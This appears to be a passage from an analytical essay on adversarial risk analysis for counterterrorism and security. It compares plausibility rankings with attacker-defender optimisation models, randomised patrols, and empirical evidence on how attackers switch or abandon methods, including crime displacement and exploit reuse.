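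In Brown and Cox's second example, the attacker has little idea which attack would work, so he attempts whichever one the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed after all protective measures are in place. This makes the ranking self-fulfilling. They observe that a random number generator would have been as accurate as the experts, because the attacker would have followed any ranking.

Ezell and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They accept that adversaries watch the defence and shift their preferences, but think analysts can start from a baseline of current defences and reassess the probabilities whenever the defences change. Their example is equipment that protects airliners against shoulder-fired missiles. Experts judged that it would strongly deter terrorists from using such missiles, so an analyst can lower the probability of a missile attack.

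This works if the attacker's response settles down. It doesn't work against the attacker who always picks the middle of the list. If the defender notices and moves the middle attack to the top, another attack becomes the middle one, the attacker switches to it, and the new ranking is as wrong as the old. The only stable forecast would rate all five attacks as equally likely, which is no longer a ranking, and it would be stable only if the attacker then chose at random. With the attacker who copies the defender, every ranking is stable, so a ranking's accuracy is not evidence of the quality of the analysis.

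An attacker doesn't need to see a risk ranking if the defender acts on it, because large protective measures are hard to hide. The Council's reviewers assumed for this reason that major defence investments would be visible. The argument therefore doesn't require terrorists to read risk assessments. Few do, and the results of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment were classified. The attacker who picks the third item on a list is a contrived example.

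Ezell and colleagues also concede that it is "next to impossible" to determine whether an adversary knows about a new defence and has adjusted to it. They therefore suggest showing decision-makers the reassessed risks alongside the baseline. The suggestion is sensible, but in making it they largely grant premise 3, because a decision-maker with two different rankings still has to decide which attack to guard against, and that choice depends on how the attacker responds.

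### Unequal information

Keeping the analysis secret would reduce the feedback, but the attacker might still know more than the defender. Brown and Cox illustrate the effect with an attacker who can choose between two plans. Both sides initially believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. Without protection, either plan would kill 1 million people if it succeeded.

The defender can guard one target heavily, which would reduce the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which would reduce them to 200,000 at either. Neither option makes an attack less likely to succeed, and the attacker cares only about success, so the defender's choice doesn't affect which target the attacker picks.

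On the shared estimates, the attacker should choose B. If it does, guarding only B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000) and splitting the defence saves 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000), so the defender should guard only B.

Now suppose the attacker can investigate B beforehand and find out for certain whether it will work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, in which case the attacker uses B and succeeds. There is a 40% chance that the answer is no, and the attacker then tries A, which works 30% of the time. The expected numbers of lives saved are now:

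- *Guarding only B:* 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.
- *Guarding both lightly:* (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000.

Splitting the defence is now better by 36,000 lives. The defender ranked the two plans correctly, since B is still the more likely attack, but was wrong to give no weight to A, which the attacker will use whenever the research shows that B would fail.

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can investigate both plans, and who prefers A if both would work. The attacker then uses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In the remaining 28% of cases neither plan would work, and there is no attack. Their assumptions give the following expected deaths:

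| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Deaths if only B has protection | Deaths if both have light protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The chance that the attacker will use A is therefore 0, 0.4 or 0.3, although the defender knows the same things about the two plans in each case. (The article later lists 0.3, 0.4 and 1, but none of its cases produces the 1.) A defender who cannot tell which row applies and wants to limit the worst outcome should protect both targets. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of hedging when the attacker's information is unknown.

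They also write that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because only then might there be no attack. This is true of the probability of an attack but not of the expected harm. Without any protection, expected deaths are 600,000 if the attacker can learn nothing and 720,000 in the other two cases, because a better-informed attacker wastes fewer attempts, even though they sometimes decide not to attack.

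### When past attacks mislead

A long record of real attacks can make the effects of a defender's ignorance worse, as Brown and Cox show with an invented set of data. In their example, the defender has records of more than 2,000 attacks of two types and can improve the defences against only one. Some of the attackers were well-trained elites and the rest were ordinary members of the group, but the defender doesn't know this.

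| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

In the combined figures, the defender looks about four times as vulnerable to type A. Yet both elite and ordinary attackers succeed about twice as often with type B. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because the elites, who are better at both types, nearly always chose it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

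Suppose the defender strengthens defences against type A, and all the attackers switch to type B (an extreme case of displacement). The defender would expect only 11% of attacks to succeed, based on the combined figures. But if each group keeps its own success rate for type B, the overall rate will rise from 29% to 49%.

The example doesn't explain why elite attackers used type B in only 11 of their 1,011 attacks if they succeed with it 91% of the time. Perhaps type A takes fewer resources or achieves more when it works. If a successful type A attack does much more damage, the defender may be right to guard against it even though more attacks would then succeed. So the figures show that the defender cannot infer the effect of a new defence from past success rates, but not that guarding against type A would be a mistake.

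### Can analysts allow for what terrorists know?

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, rejected the charge that intelligence analysts overlook the attacker's information, calling it an "obvious fact" that analysts consider what terrorists know when assessing the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they do not have. In the invented data, an analyst who has never heard of the two groups of attackers cannot allow for the difference between them, even after careful thought about the terrorists' point of view.

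An analyst who doesn't know what the attacker has learned can still assign probabilities to the possibilities. In the two-plan example, if the analyst gives each row of the table a one-in-three chance, the expected deaths are 194,000 from guarding only B and 136,000 from splitting the defence. Splitting is therefore the better choice under ordinary probability, as it is when hedging against the worst case. The first analysis went wrong because it left out the attacker's research. Brown and Cox agree that analysts can model such research with decision trees or games, but an analyst can only do so after thinking of the research.

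The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict conflict. Brown and Cox cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasts as evidence that expert probabilities are slightly less useful than random guesses. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, some people clearly beat chance on geopolitical questions, so the 2005 study is no longer a good reason to dismiss all such forecasts.

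Ezell and Collins pointed to a crisis-warning system developed for the US military, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox answered with an evaluation of that system in which naive models came close to meeting the same standards. These models relied on recent events and a few fixed facts, such as a country's population and whether it had mountains. A forecast that repeats the recent past will usually be right, because most countries at peace stay at peace, but it will miss every new conflict. A high accuracy score of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can anticipate an attacker's change of plan.

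### What a toy example can prove

Ezell and Collins also complained that Brown and Cox had offered "simple toy examples" without showing that their methods would scale up to real terrorism risk. Brown and Cox replied, correctly, that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is all the five-step argument requires, because a rule that leads to the wrong defence in even one consistent case isn't valid in general, however artificial the case.

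Ezell and colleagues, however, had called expected loss a *useful* indicator, and a useful indicator can sometimes be wrong. To show that the formula is useless, a critic would need to know how often real attackers resemble the ones in the examples, and the examples don't provide that evidence. The examples also don't show that the alternatives would work better on a problem as large as bioterrorism, which was the other half of the complaint.

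With Brown and Cox's own numbers, the conventional analysis sometimes gives the right answer. Suppose the attacker's research can only move the estimated chance of success for B to 40% or 80%, and for A to 25% or 35%. B remains the better plan whatever the research shows, so the attacker always chooses it and the defender should guard it. Even when the attacker might be able to find out for certain whether B will work, the defender does better to guard only B unless the chance that the attacker can do so is above 62.5%.

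## Attacker-defender models, which predict the adversary's choice

In each of Brown and Cox's examples, the defender could choose well only after working out what the attacker would do. An *attacker-defender model* includes that step in the calculation. The analyst lists what the defender can protect and what the attacker can do, finds the attacker's best response to each possible defence, and picks the defence that leaves the smallest loss. This method doesn't require the analyst to supply a probability of attack beforehand.

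Write w for a defence, x for an attack and L(w, x) for the resulting loss. The defender then solves:

minimise over w the maximum over x of L(w, x).

This is a two-level problem, because the attacker's maximisation sits inside the defender's minimisation.

The payments firm faces a problem of this kind, which is easier to state as making the cost to break as large as possible. If a unit of shock costs the saboteur 1 in system 1 and 2 in system 2, breaking the firm costs 5 through system 1 and 7.5 through system 2. Suppose the firm can reduce its exposures by at most 2 in total. If it takes the whole reduction from system 1, the saboteur switches to system 2, where breaking the firm still costs 7.5. The best plan takes 4/3 from system 1 and 2/3 from system 2, after which either route costs 9. Optimal defences often leave the attacker indifferent between routes in this way, because making one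 route harder than the next-best one gains the defender nothing.

Defenders can usually do something after an attack too. Grid operators reroute power, and drivers take another bridge. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, therefore add a third level:

minimise over w the maximum over x of the minimum over y of f(y),

where y is a way of running the damaged system and f(y) is the cost of running it that way, including the cost of unmet demand. They call this a defender-attacker-defender model, after the order of the moves. In their terms, an "attacker-defender" model is a narrower problem in which the analyst takes the defences as given and looks for the worst attack.

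They applied the narrower model to the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores crude oil underground for emergencies. For each of several defence plans, they raised the number of components an attacker could destroy and recalculated how much oil the system could still deliver. With no protection, destroying the two storage sites cut output to zero. If the government protected a "backbone" of core components, the attacker had to destroy at least seven others to push output below half. This is a reverse stress test in which failure means losing more than half the output, and the result is the minimum number of components an attacker must destroy (seven) instead of a probability.

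### Solving the three-level problem

The main worked example in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* is a test grid with 69 power lines. The attacker can cut four lines, and the defender can make eight invulnerable. There are more than 800,000 possible attacks and more than 8 billion possible defenses, so nobody can check every pairing.

It helps to begin with the last move, which is to run the surviving lines as cheaply as possible once the defence and the attack are fixed. Engineers can work out how to do this with a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which all costs and limits are proportional to the quantities involved. Power companies solve such problems routinely.

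The attacker's problem is harder, because the attacker is trying to maximise a cost that the operator is trying to minimise. Brown and colleagues solve it using duality. Every linear minimisation has a corresponding maximisation, its dual, with the same optimal value. Replacing the operator's minimisation with its dual lets them combine the two parts into a single maximisation, which standard software can solve. To keep the combined problem linear, they model an attack as a charge for using a line instead of removing the line. The charge is so high that the operator would rather leave customers without power than use the line.

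The defender's choice cannot be merged in the same way. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, explain how to handle it by building up a list of attacks:

1. Start with no protection, find the worst attack and put it on the list.
2. Find the defence that does best against the attacks on the list.
3. Find the worst attack against that defence and add it to the list.
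4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the two answers are close enough.

The figure from step 2 is too optimistic, because the attacker may have better options that are not yet on the list. The defender can be sure of losing no more than the figure from step 3, because that defence is available. The true optimum lies between the highest figure found in step 2 and the lowest loss found in step 3. Alderson and colleagues stopped when the gap between these two was 1%.

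They tried the method on the old Prussian city of Königsberg, which had seven bridges. In their model, 7,600 people cross the city on a busy morning, and the loss is their average travel time, which is 37.6 minutes if nobody attacks. The table shows what happens when terrorists can destroy two of the bridges, labeled a to g.

| Bridges the city can protect | Best bridges to protect | Bridges the attacker then destroys | Average travel time (minutes) |
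|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | c, d | 82.1 |
| 1 | c | a, b | 75.9 |
| 2 | b, d | c, g | 65.3 |
| 3 | b, c, d | a, f | 58.9 |
| 4 | b, c, f, g | a, d | 55.0 |

If the city can afford to protect only one bridge, the best choice is c, but if it can afford two, the best choice is b and d. Bridges b and d connect the central island to opposite banks of the river, so protecting both keeps each bank connected to the island. The city therefore cannot make the best choice at every budget by working down a fixed priority list, even one that ranks bridges by the damage their loss would do.

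Simpler rules for predicting the attack did badly as well. Destroying two bridges at random would add 18.9 minutes to the average journey, but destroying the worst pair would add 44.5. Bridge d carries the most traffic, yet losing it alone would cause less delay than losing c or g, because drivers can get around it more easily.

With the third level, the city can also compare protecting old bridges with building new ones. If it builds one extra, invulnerable bridge and protects one of the old ones, the average journey takes 53.5 minutes after the worst two-bridge attack. That is better than protecting four of the old bridges and building nothing.

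On the power grid, the worst attack against an undefended system costs $915,023 an hour, with each megawatt-hour of unmet demand counted as $1,000. If the defender protects the four lines in that attack and the best four others, the attacker cuts different lines, which costs $538,192 an hour. The optimal defence protects only two of the original four lines and reduces the cost to $421,028 an hour. Cutting the two left exposed is then no longer the attacker's best option, because they did the most damage only in combination with the others. Preparing fully for the single worst scenario is therefore a mistake here, much as preparing for the most plausible one is, because the attacker can switch to another.

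### One guard and two sites

These models assume that the attacker can see the finished defences, because bridges and power lines stay where they are. Guards can move, though, and the defender can keep their positions on a given day secret.

Suppose one guard has to protect a warehouse worth 10 and a shop worth 4. An attacker who strikes the unguarded site destroys it, and an attack on the guarded site fails.

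| | Attack on the warehouse | Attack on the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at the warehouse | 0 | 4 |
| Guard at the shop | 10 | 0 |

If the guard always stands at the warehouse, the attacker goes to the shop and the defender loses 4. If the guard always stands at the shop, the defender loses 10.

Now suppose the guard chooses at random each morning and goes to the warehouse with probability p. The defender loses 10(1 − p) on average if the attacker chooses the warehouse, and 4p if the attacker chooses the shop. The attacker picks the target with the larger expected loss, so the defender does best by making the two equal. This gives p = 5/7 and an expected loss of 20/7, or about 2.86. Randomising reduces the expected loss by more than a quarter without a second guard.

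A *mixed strategy* is a rule that chooses among actions at random, with fixed probabilities. The attacker needs one too, because if it struck the warehouse on most days, the guard would stay there. If the probability of an attack on the shop is q, the defender loses 4q with the guard at the warehouse and 10(1 − q) with the guard at the shop. These losses are equal when q is also 5/7. Neither side can then gain by changing its probabilities, so the two strategies form an *equilibrium*.

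The attacker therefore strikes the less valuable site five times out of seven. If the warehouse were worth 20, the attacker would strike the shop five times out of six, because the guard would spend even more time at the warehouse. The model produces these probabilities, and they reverse the intuitive ranking, which puts the most valuable target first.

Using even these correct probabilities as a priority list would be a mistake. The shop receives more attacks because the guard is usually elsewhere, and a planner who responded by stationing the guard there would lose the warehouse. The 5/7 figure is also not a strong prediction about any particular attacker, who gains the same from either site when the guard follows the optimal rule. It is the attack frequency at which the guard has no reason to change that rule.

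The saving depends on keeping the guard's position each day secret. If the attacker can see where the guard is each morning, the attacker goes to the other site, and the best the defender can do is keep the guard at the warehouse and lose 4. The saving remains even if the attacker knows the probability of 5/7.

### Patrols at Yuma and Los Angeles

A model of border security around Yuma, Arizona, shows how much secrecy may help a defender. Brown and colleagues assumed that an infiltrator enters from Mexico by whichever route has the lowest chance of detection. With no new security, the best route ran through downtown Yuma and the chance of detection was 4%. It rose to only 11% with two checkpoints, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 stretches of road, because all of these were visible and the infiltrator could plan around them. One hidden field of sensors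 and two surprise roadblocks on the downtown route raised it to 60%.

The 60% would not last, since people would eventually learn about the roadblocks and use another route. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a game like the one with the guard, in which the patrols keep changing. They also have little trust in the absolute percentages and trust the comparison between plans more.

Los Angeles International Airport began to randomise patrols this way in August 2007, using a program called ARMOR written by researchers at the University of Southern California. ARMOR scheduled police checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. The schedules were random but weighted, so the police went more often to places where an attack would do the most harm.

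It is hard to tell whether such a program prevents attacks. Terrorist attacks on any one airport are so rare that several quiet years would be likely with or without it. Arrests and weapons seizures at checkpoints are more common, but most of the people involved are not terrorists. A rise could mean either better checkpoints or more offenders, and a fall could mean that the program is deterring offenders. Researchers can calculate how much better the schedule performs than evenly random patrols, but the calculation uses the payoffs from the same game and so assumes that they are right. An evaluation can show more convincingly that the schedule is hard to predict and that the police follow it. This is useful to know, particularly if the alternative is an officer who tries to vary the patrols from memory, but it is not evidence of fewer attacks.

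### When the attacker's aims are uncertain

In the game with the guard, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, which is often too simple. Brown and colleagues model dissatisfied labour unions as attackers who want to do as much damage as possible, but a union usually wants a better contract and will stop the damage when it gets one. Terrorists may also care about things other than damage. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) suggests that a target such as the Statue of Liberty may attract them more than the likely deaths and economic losses would explain.

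Bier criticises earlier game-theoretic models because they imply that defenders should concentrate on one target or a few. She notes that nobody would spend the entire US security budget on smallpox, since terrorists may have no access to the virus or may fear an epidemic among their own people. In her model, the attacker sees how well the defender has protected each of two sites, but the defender has only a probability distribution over how much the attacker values each one. The attacker chooses the site where value multiplied by the chance of success is higher, so the probability of an attack on either site depends on the protection of both.

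One consequence is that making a site more secure can increase the defender's expected loss. Suppose the attacker values two sites equally, but the defender would lose 4 from a successful attack on site A and 10 from one on site B. An attack has a 60% chance of success at A and a 50% chance at B, so the attacker chooses A and the expected loss is 2.4. If the defender then reduces the chance at A to 40%, the attacker switches to B and the expected loss rises to 5. Bier concludes that occasional small attacks may be a sign that a defence is working.

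She also finds that the defender prefers to make the allocation public, because visible protection steers the attacker towards less harmful targets. The result from Yuma appears to contradict this, but the gain there came from people whose beliefs about the defences were out of date, and it would disappear as they corrected them. A police force can also combine publicity and secrecy by announcing how often it patrols each terminal but keeping each day's schedule secret.

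*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) sets out a general framework of the same name that accounts more fully for the defender's uncertainty about the attacker. The defender first uses probability distributions to describe what the attacker might want and believe, and then calculates how often each attack would be the attacker's best choice.

In the warehouse and shop example, suppose the defender knows that the attacker values the shop at 4, but thinks the attacker is equally likely to value the warehouse at anything from 0 to 20. If the guard is at the warehouse three days out of four, an attack on the shop is worth 3 to the attacker. An attack on the warehouse is worth a quarter of its value, so the attacker prefers it only if that value is above 12, which has a probability of 40%. The defender's expected loss is (0.4 × 2.5) + (0.6 × 3) = 2.8, the lowest achievable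 under these assumptions. If the guard were at the warehouse five days out of seven, the probability of an attack there would be 50%. The model recalculates this probability for each defence under consideration, whereas an expert who estimated it directly would have to revise the estimate each time.

Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, apply the method to undercover marshals on American flights. Terrorists have to decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing whether marshals are on board. In this illustrative example, the defender scores outcomes as follows:

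- With marshals on the flights, a successful hijacking scores 0 and anything else scores 80.
- Without marshals, a successful hijacking scores 10 and anything else scores 100.

An attempt has a 10% chance of success against marshals and an 80% chance otherwise. If the probability of an attempt is π, the expected score is 80 − 8π with marshals and 100 − 72π without them. Marshals are therefore worth having if π is above about 31%.

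To estimate π, the analyst draws possible terrorists at random. One terrorist might value a successful hijacking at 90, a failed one at 0 and no attempt at 20. The same terrorist might believe that an attempt has a 25% chance of success with marshals and 75% without, and that the chance of marshals is 60%. An attempt is then worth 90 × (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 40.5 to this terrorist, which is more than 20, so the terrorist tries. After thousands of draws, the share who try is the estimate of π.

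The terrorists' belief that marshals are 60% likely to be on board is the difficult input to assess, because the defender has to consider how the terrorists think she makes her decision. That depends on what they think she expects of them, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua follow this reasoning as far as the available intelligence supports. They then use a direct estimate or a deliberately uninformative distribution, and test whether the answer is sensitive to that final input.

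Standard game theory avoids the endless chain by assuming that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, or at least agree on the probabilities of what they don't know. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic in counterterrorism, where each side tries to hide this information. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) adds that game theory generally leads to "pessimistic and expensive solutions" because it assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible.

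### Bioterrorism and container screening

Some of the people who built these models had also criticised the DHS bioterrorism assessment of 2006. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, by Parnell, Borio and colleagues including Gerald Brown and David Banks, repeated the National Research Council's criticisms. Brown and Banks also worked on the alternatives. Banks's talk *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*, based partly on his experience on the review panel, covered three alternatives from people who had reviewed the department's methods.

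*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) presents a defender-attacker-defender model of bioterrorism. The defender invests before an attack, the attacker makes choices during it, and the defender responds afterwards. Unlike the bridge and grid examples, the model includes chance events between these decisions, such as whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. Analysts can use the model to estimate the risk with current defences and how much a new investment would reduce that risk.

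An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from the department's event tree. Suppose an attack with agent A would kill 1,000 people on average and an attack with agent B would kill 600, and the attacker wants to kill as many as possible. A vaccine stockpile would reduce deaths from agent A to 300. If the analyst keeps the probability of agent A fixed at 100%, the stockpile appears to save 700 lives. But the attacker would switch to agent B, so the stockpile would save only 400, which may still be enough to justify buying it.

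The data in Parnell and colleagues' example are also hypothetical, so the example shows how the calculation works but cannot be used to decide which vaccines a government should buy.

Applying the methods to the same problem allows a fairer comparison. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other methods to the screening of shipping containers for radiological material. They compared each method's assumptions, the probabilities it required, the level of risk it gave and what a manager might learn from it.

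They found that estimating the distribution of an attacker's possible decisions is complex, particularly when the attacker adapts to the defence. Adversarial risk analysis and related methods break the task into smaller judgements and show explicitly how the risk shifts when the attacker adapts. This supports replacing an expert's single guess with a model of the attacker's decision, but the test used illustrative examples, so it couldn't establish which method predicts real attackers best. Someone also has to make the smaller judgements, and an expert who doesn't know how likely terrorists are to choose a container may not know how much the terrorists would value success either.

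### Rationality, payoffs and missing attacks

Critics of these models often begin by questioning the attacker's rationality. *In the Opponent's Shoes*, by Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, lists three common assumptions: that terrorists choose rationally, judge actions by their consequences, and assess the situation objectively. The paper argues that terrorists are neither fully rational nor irrational, and proposes changing the models to match. For instance, an analyst modeling a suicide attacker's preferences could give the cause more weight than the attacker's own life.

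Brown and colleagues answer that assuming a perfect attacker is prudent, because an attacker who makes mistakes can do no more damage than one who doesn't. For example, under the optimal rule, which puts the guard at the warehouse five days out of seven, the expected loss is 2.86 no matter which site the attacker chooses or why.

The worst-case schedule is safe, but it can lead to a larger expected loss than necessary. Suppose intelligence indicates that the attacker values the warehouse at only 5 and the shop at 4. If this is correct, the defender can keep the guard at the warehouse slightly more than five days out of nine, and the attacker will still prefer the shop. The expected loss is then about 2.22, which is 0.64 less than under the worst-case schedule, where the guard spends too much time at the warehouse. But if the intelligence is wrong and the attacker values the warehouse at 10,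 the same five-in-nine schedule leads to an attack on the warehouse and an expected loss of about 4.44. Whether to plan for the worst case or for a particular kind of attacker therefore depends largely on how far the defender trusts the intelligence.

Guesses about an attacker's payoffs cause similar trouble. Alderson and colleagues avoid guessing the attacker's aims by assuming that the attacker wants to maximise the defender's loss. They measure that loss with models engineers have already tested, such as standard models of traffic or power flow, and warn against made-up substitutes. This works well for a bridge or a power line, where delays and lost power can be measured, but less well for panic after a biological attack or the propaganda value of a landmark.

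The analyst also has to guess the attacker budget, meaning the resources an adversary has. In Königsberg, protecting one bridge keeps the city connected if terrorists can destroy two, but if they can destroy three, they can disconnect the city whichever bridge it protects. Brown and colleagues recommend solving the model for a range of attacker budgets, which at least shows where a slightly stronger attacker would do far more damage.

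None of these remedies helps with an attack that is missing from the list. To keep the grid example simple, Brown and colleagues let the attacker cut only power lines, so the optimal defence does not cover generators or transformers. By 2006 the team had about 70 case studies in which groups, typically of military officers studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, gathered public data on real systems and looked for the worst attack. The best targets were sometimes not the obvious ones, but these surprises were new combinations of actions that someone had already put into the model. If the defender in the guard's game has forgotten a third site, worth 6, the schedule never puts a guard there. An attacker who notices the site will cause a loss of 6, more than twice the 2.86 that the optimal schedule seemed to guarantee.

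## How real attackers choose, and what plausibility can still decide

The forgotten third site, worth 6, does the defender no harm until an attacker notices it. Attacker-defender models assume that the attacker finds the best option. The argument against plausibility ranking assumes only that attackers choose by cost, chance of success and reward, but the evidence for even this weaker assumption is mixed. When a route closes, some attackers switch to another, while many others give up or carry on with a method they already know.

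### Hijackers after the metal detectors

American airports began screening all passengers for weapons in January 1973. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler expected terrorists to react as firms do to a higher price. In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders explains that if one type of attack starts to require more resources, rational terrorists will switch to similar types.

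Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this on quarterly data about transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They examined six policies by combining vector autoregression with intervention analysis. Vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, and intervention analysis estimates how much the numbers shifted once a policy began.

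After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased. Terrorists had moved to methods that didn't require carrying a gun onto an aircraft. The fall in diplomatic incidents shows that a defence can also reduce attacks it wasn't designed to stop, so displacement was only part of the response.

It is hard to credit the metal detectors with the whole fall in hijackings. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had been heading for Havana, and the effects of two changes made six weeks apart are hard to separate in quarterly data. This matters less for the question of whether attackers switched to other kinds of attack, because losing a refuge also makes hijacking less attractive.

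CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime-prevention programmes, rates airport screening "promising" because it significantly reduced hijackings. That rating leaves out the kidnappings and assassinations. A count of all attacks can also mislead. According to a US National Science Foundation article, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but more harm to people.

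### Offenders who give up

Criminologists have looked for displacement far more often than terrorism researchers have, and they usually don't find it. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder in a particular place, such as better locks, lighting and street closures. Guerette and Bowers could check whether crime had moved in 102 of these evaluations. They also looked for the opposite effect, *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime also falls outside the places or offences the measure covered.

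The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives their results by type:

| Where crime might have moved | Number of checks | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
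| All types | 572 | 26% | 27% |

In 13 of the studies, the reviewers could also compare the size of the effects. When crime did move to nearby places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

The Center explains this with examples. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security. In the early 1990s, tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles reduced crime at the machines, and researchers found no sign that the offenders had turned to robbing banks. Nearby places may also benefit, because offenders are unsure how far the new protection extends. In *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), the European Crime Prevention Network likewise expects many offenders to give up once an easy target has gone.

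These results show that displacement is not inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about a determined attacker. Almost half of the checks were for crime in other places, and only 49 were for a change of method, which matters most to a defender comparing breaking scenarios. Some displacement is also hard to detect, for instance when a burglar takes up internet fraud. In *Appendix A*, the Center explains that reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide.

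Motivation also matters. According to the Center, career criminals and addicts are more likely than opportunists to look for another crime. A terrorist group or an extortion gang probably has more in common with the career criminal, so the 26% is likely too low for them. A firm mainly worried about bored teenagers can expect most of them to give up.

### Attackers who keep their old exploits

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) starts from the observation that attackers don't use every severe software flaw. They need an *exploit*, a working method of taking advantage of a flaw, and writing a reliable one takes skill and time. Much security advice still tells firms to fix every severe flaw, on the assumption that attackers will eventually use them all.

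In their model, an attacker already has an exploit that works on a fraction θ of N computers. Owners gradually install the update that fixes the flaw, at a rate λ, so after time t the exploit still works on

Nθe^(−λt)

computers. The attacker can pay a fixed cost for a new exploit, but if it works on the same computers as the old one, it initially adds nothing. It becomes worth buying only when enough owners have fixed the first flaw, or if it opens up computers that the old exploit couldn't reach. The model therefore predicts that attackers who go after large numbers of computers will use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to update.

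Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software, with up to three years of attacks on each. They compared successive attacks and found that, in every category of software, the second most often used the same flaw as the first. A new flaw became the more likely choice only after roughly 800 days. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same flaw.

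One apparent exception fits the model well. Attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, but the second exploit took almost no work to write because its code was little more than a rearranged copy of the first.

The test has limits. The researchers collected the data in 2013 from customers of a single company, and their statistical model explains only about 10% of the variation in the number of computers attacked. They acknowledge that the same pattern could appear if only a few people had the skill to write exploits. The model also covers only mass attackers, who don't mind whose computer they break into. A group targeting a particular bank may study it closely and use a flaw nobody else knows about.

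### How few flaws attackers use

*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a paper for the US standards agency NIST, estimates how many publicly listed flaws attackers had already exploited. For each flaw, Mell and Spring took past daily forecasts of the chance that someone would exploit it within 30 days, and combined them into a probability that someone already had. The expected share was 1.5% for flaws published since March 2023 (about 1,000 out of 66,000), 4.7% for those published since February 2022, and 14.6% for all listed flaws. Attackers have had more time to exploit older flaws, but the forecasts for those flaws are also less accurate, and nobody has measured the method's margin of error.

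Google's researchers had seen attackers use an even smaller share of the flaws disclosed so far in 2026, only 0.23%, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Many of those flaws were only weeks old, so the share should rise. VulnCheck (2026), a security company that keeps its own list of exploited flaws, found that attackers had used 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year.

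Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) why so many security weaknesses go unexploited. Some people use their dog's name as their bank password, but a thief who wants to rob strangers in bulk would have to find out many dogs' names, most of which wouldn't open an account. If each name takes a dollar's worth of effort and one in 10,000 opens an account, the thief makes money only if the average account yields more than $10,000. An attack has to be profitable on average across the people it is tried on, so a population with weak security may suffer little harm. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who already knows the dog's name, such as the account holder's ex-husband.

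A firm still can't safely take its time. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7. VulnCheck's data suggest a slower pace. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The companies presumably track different flaws and attacks. On either figure, attackers ignore most flaws but can quickly exploit the few they want.

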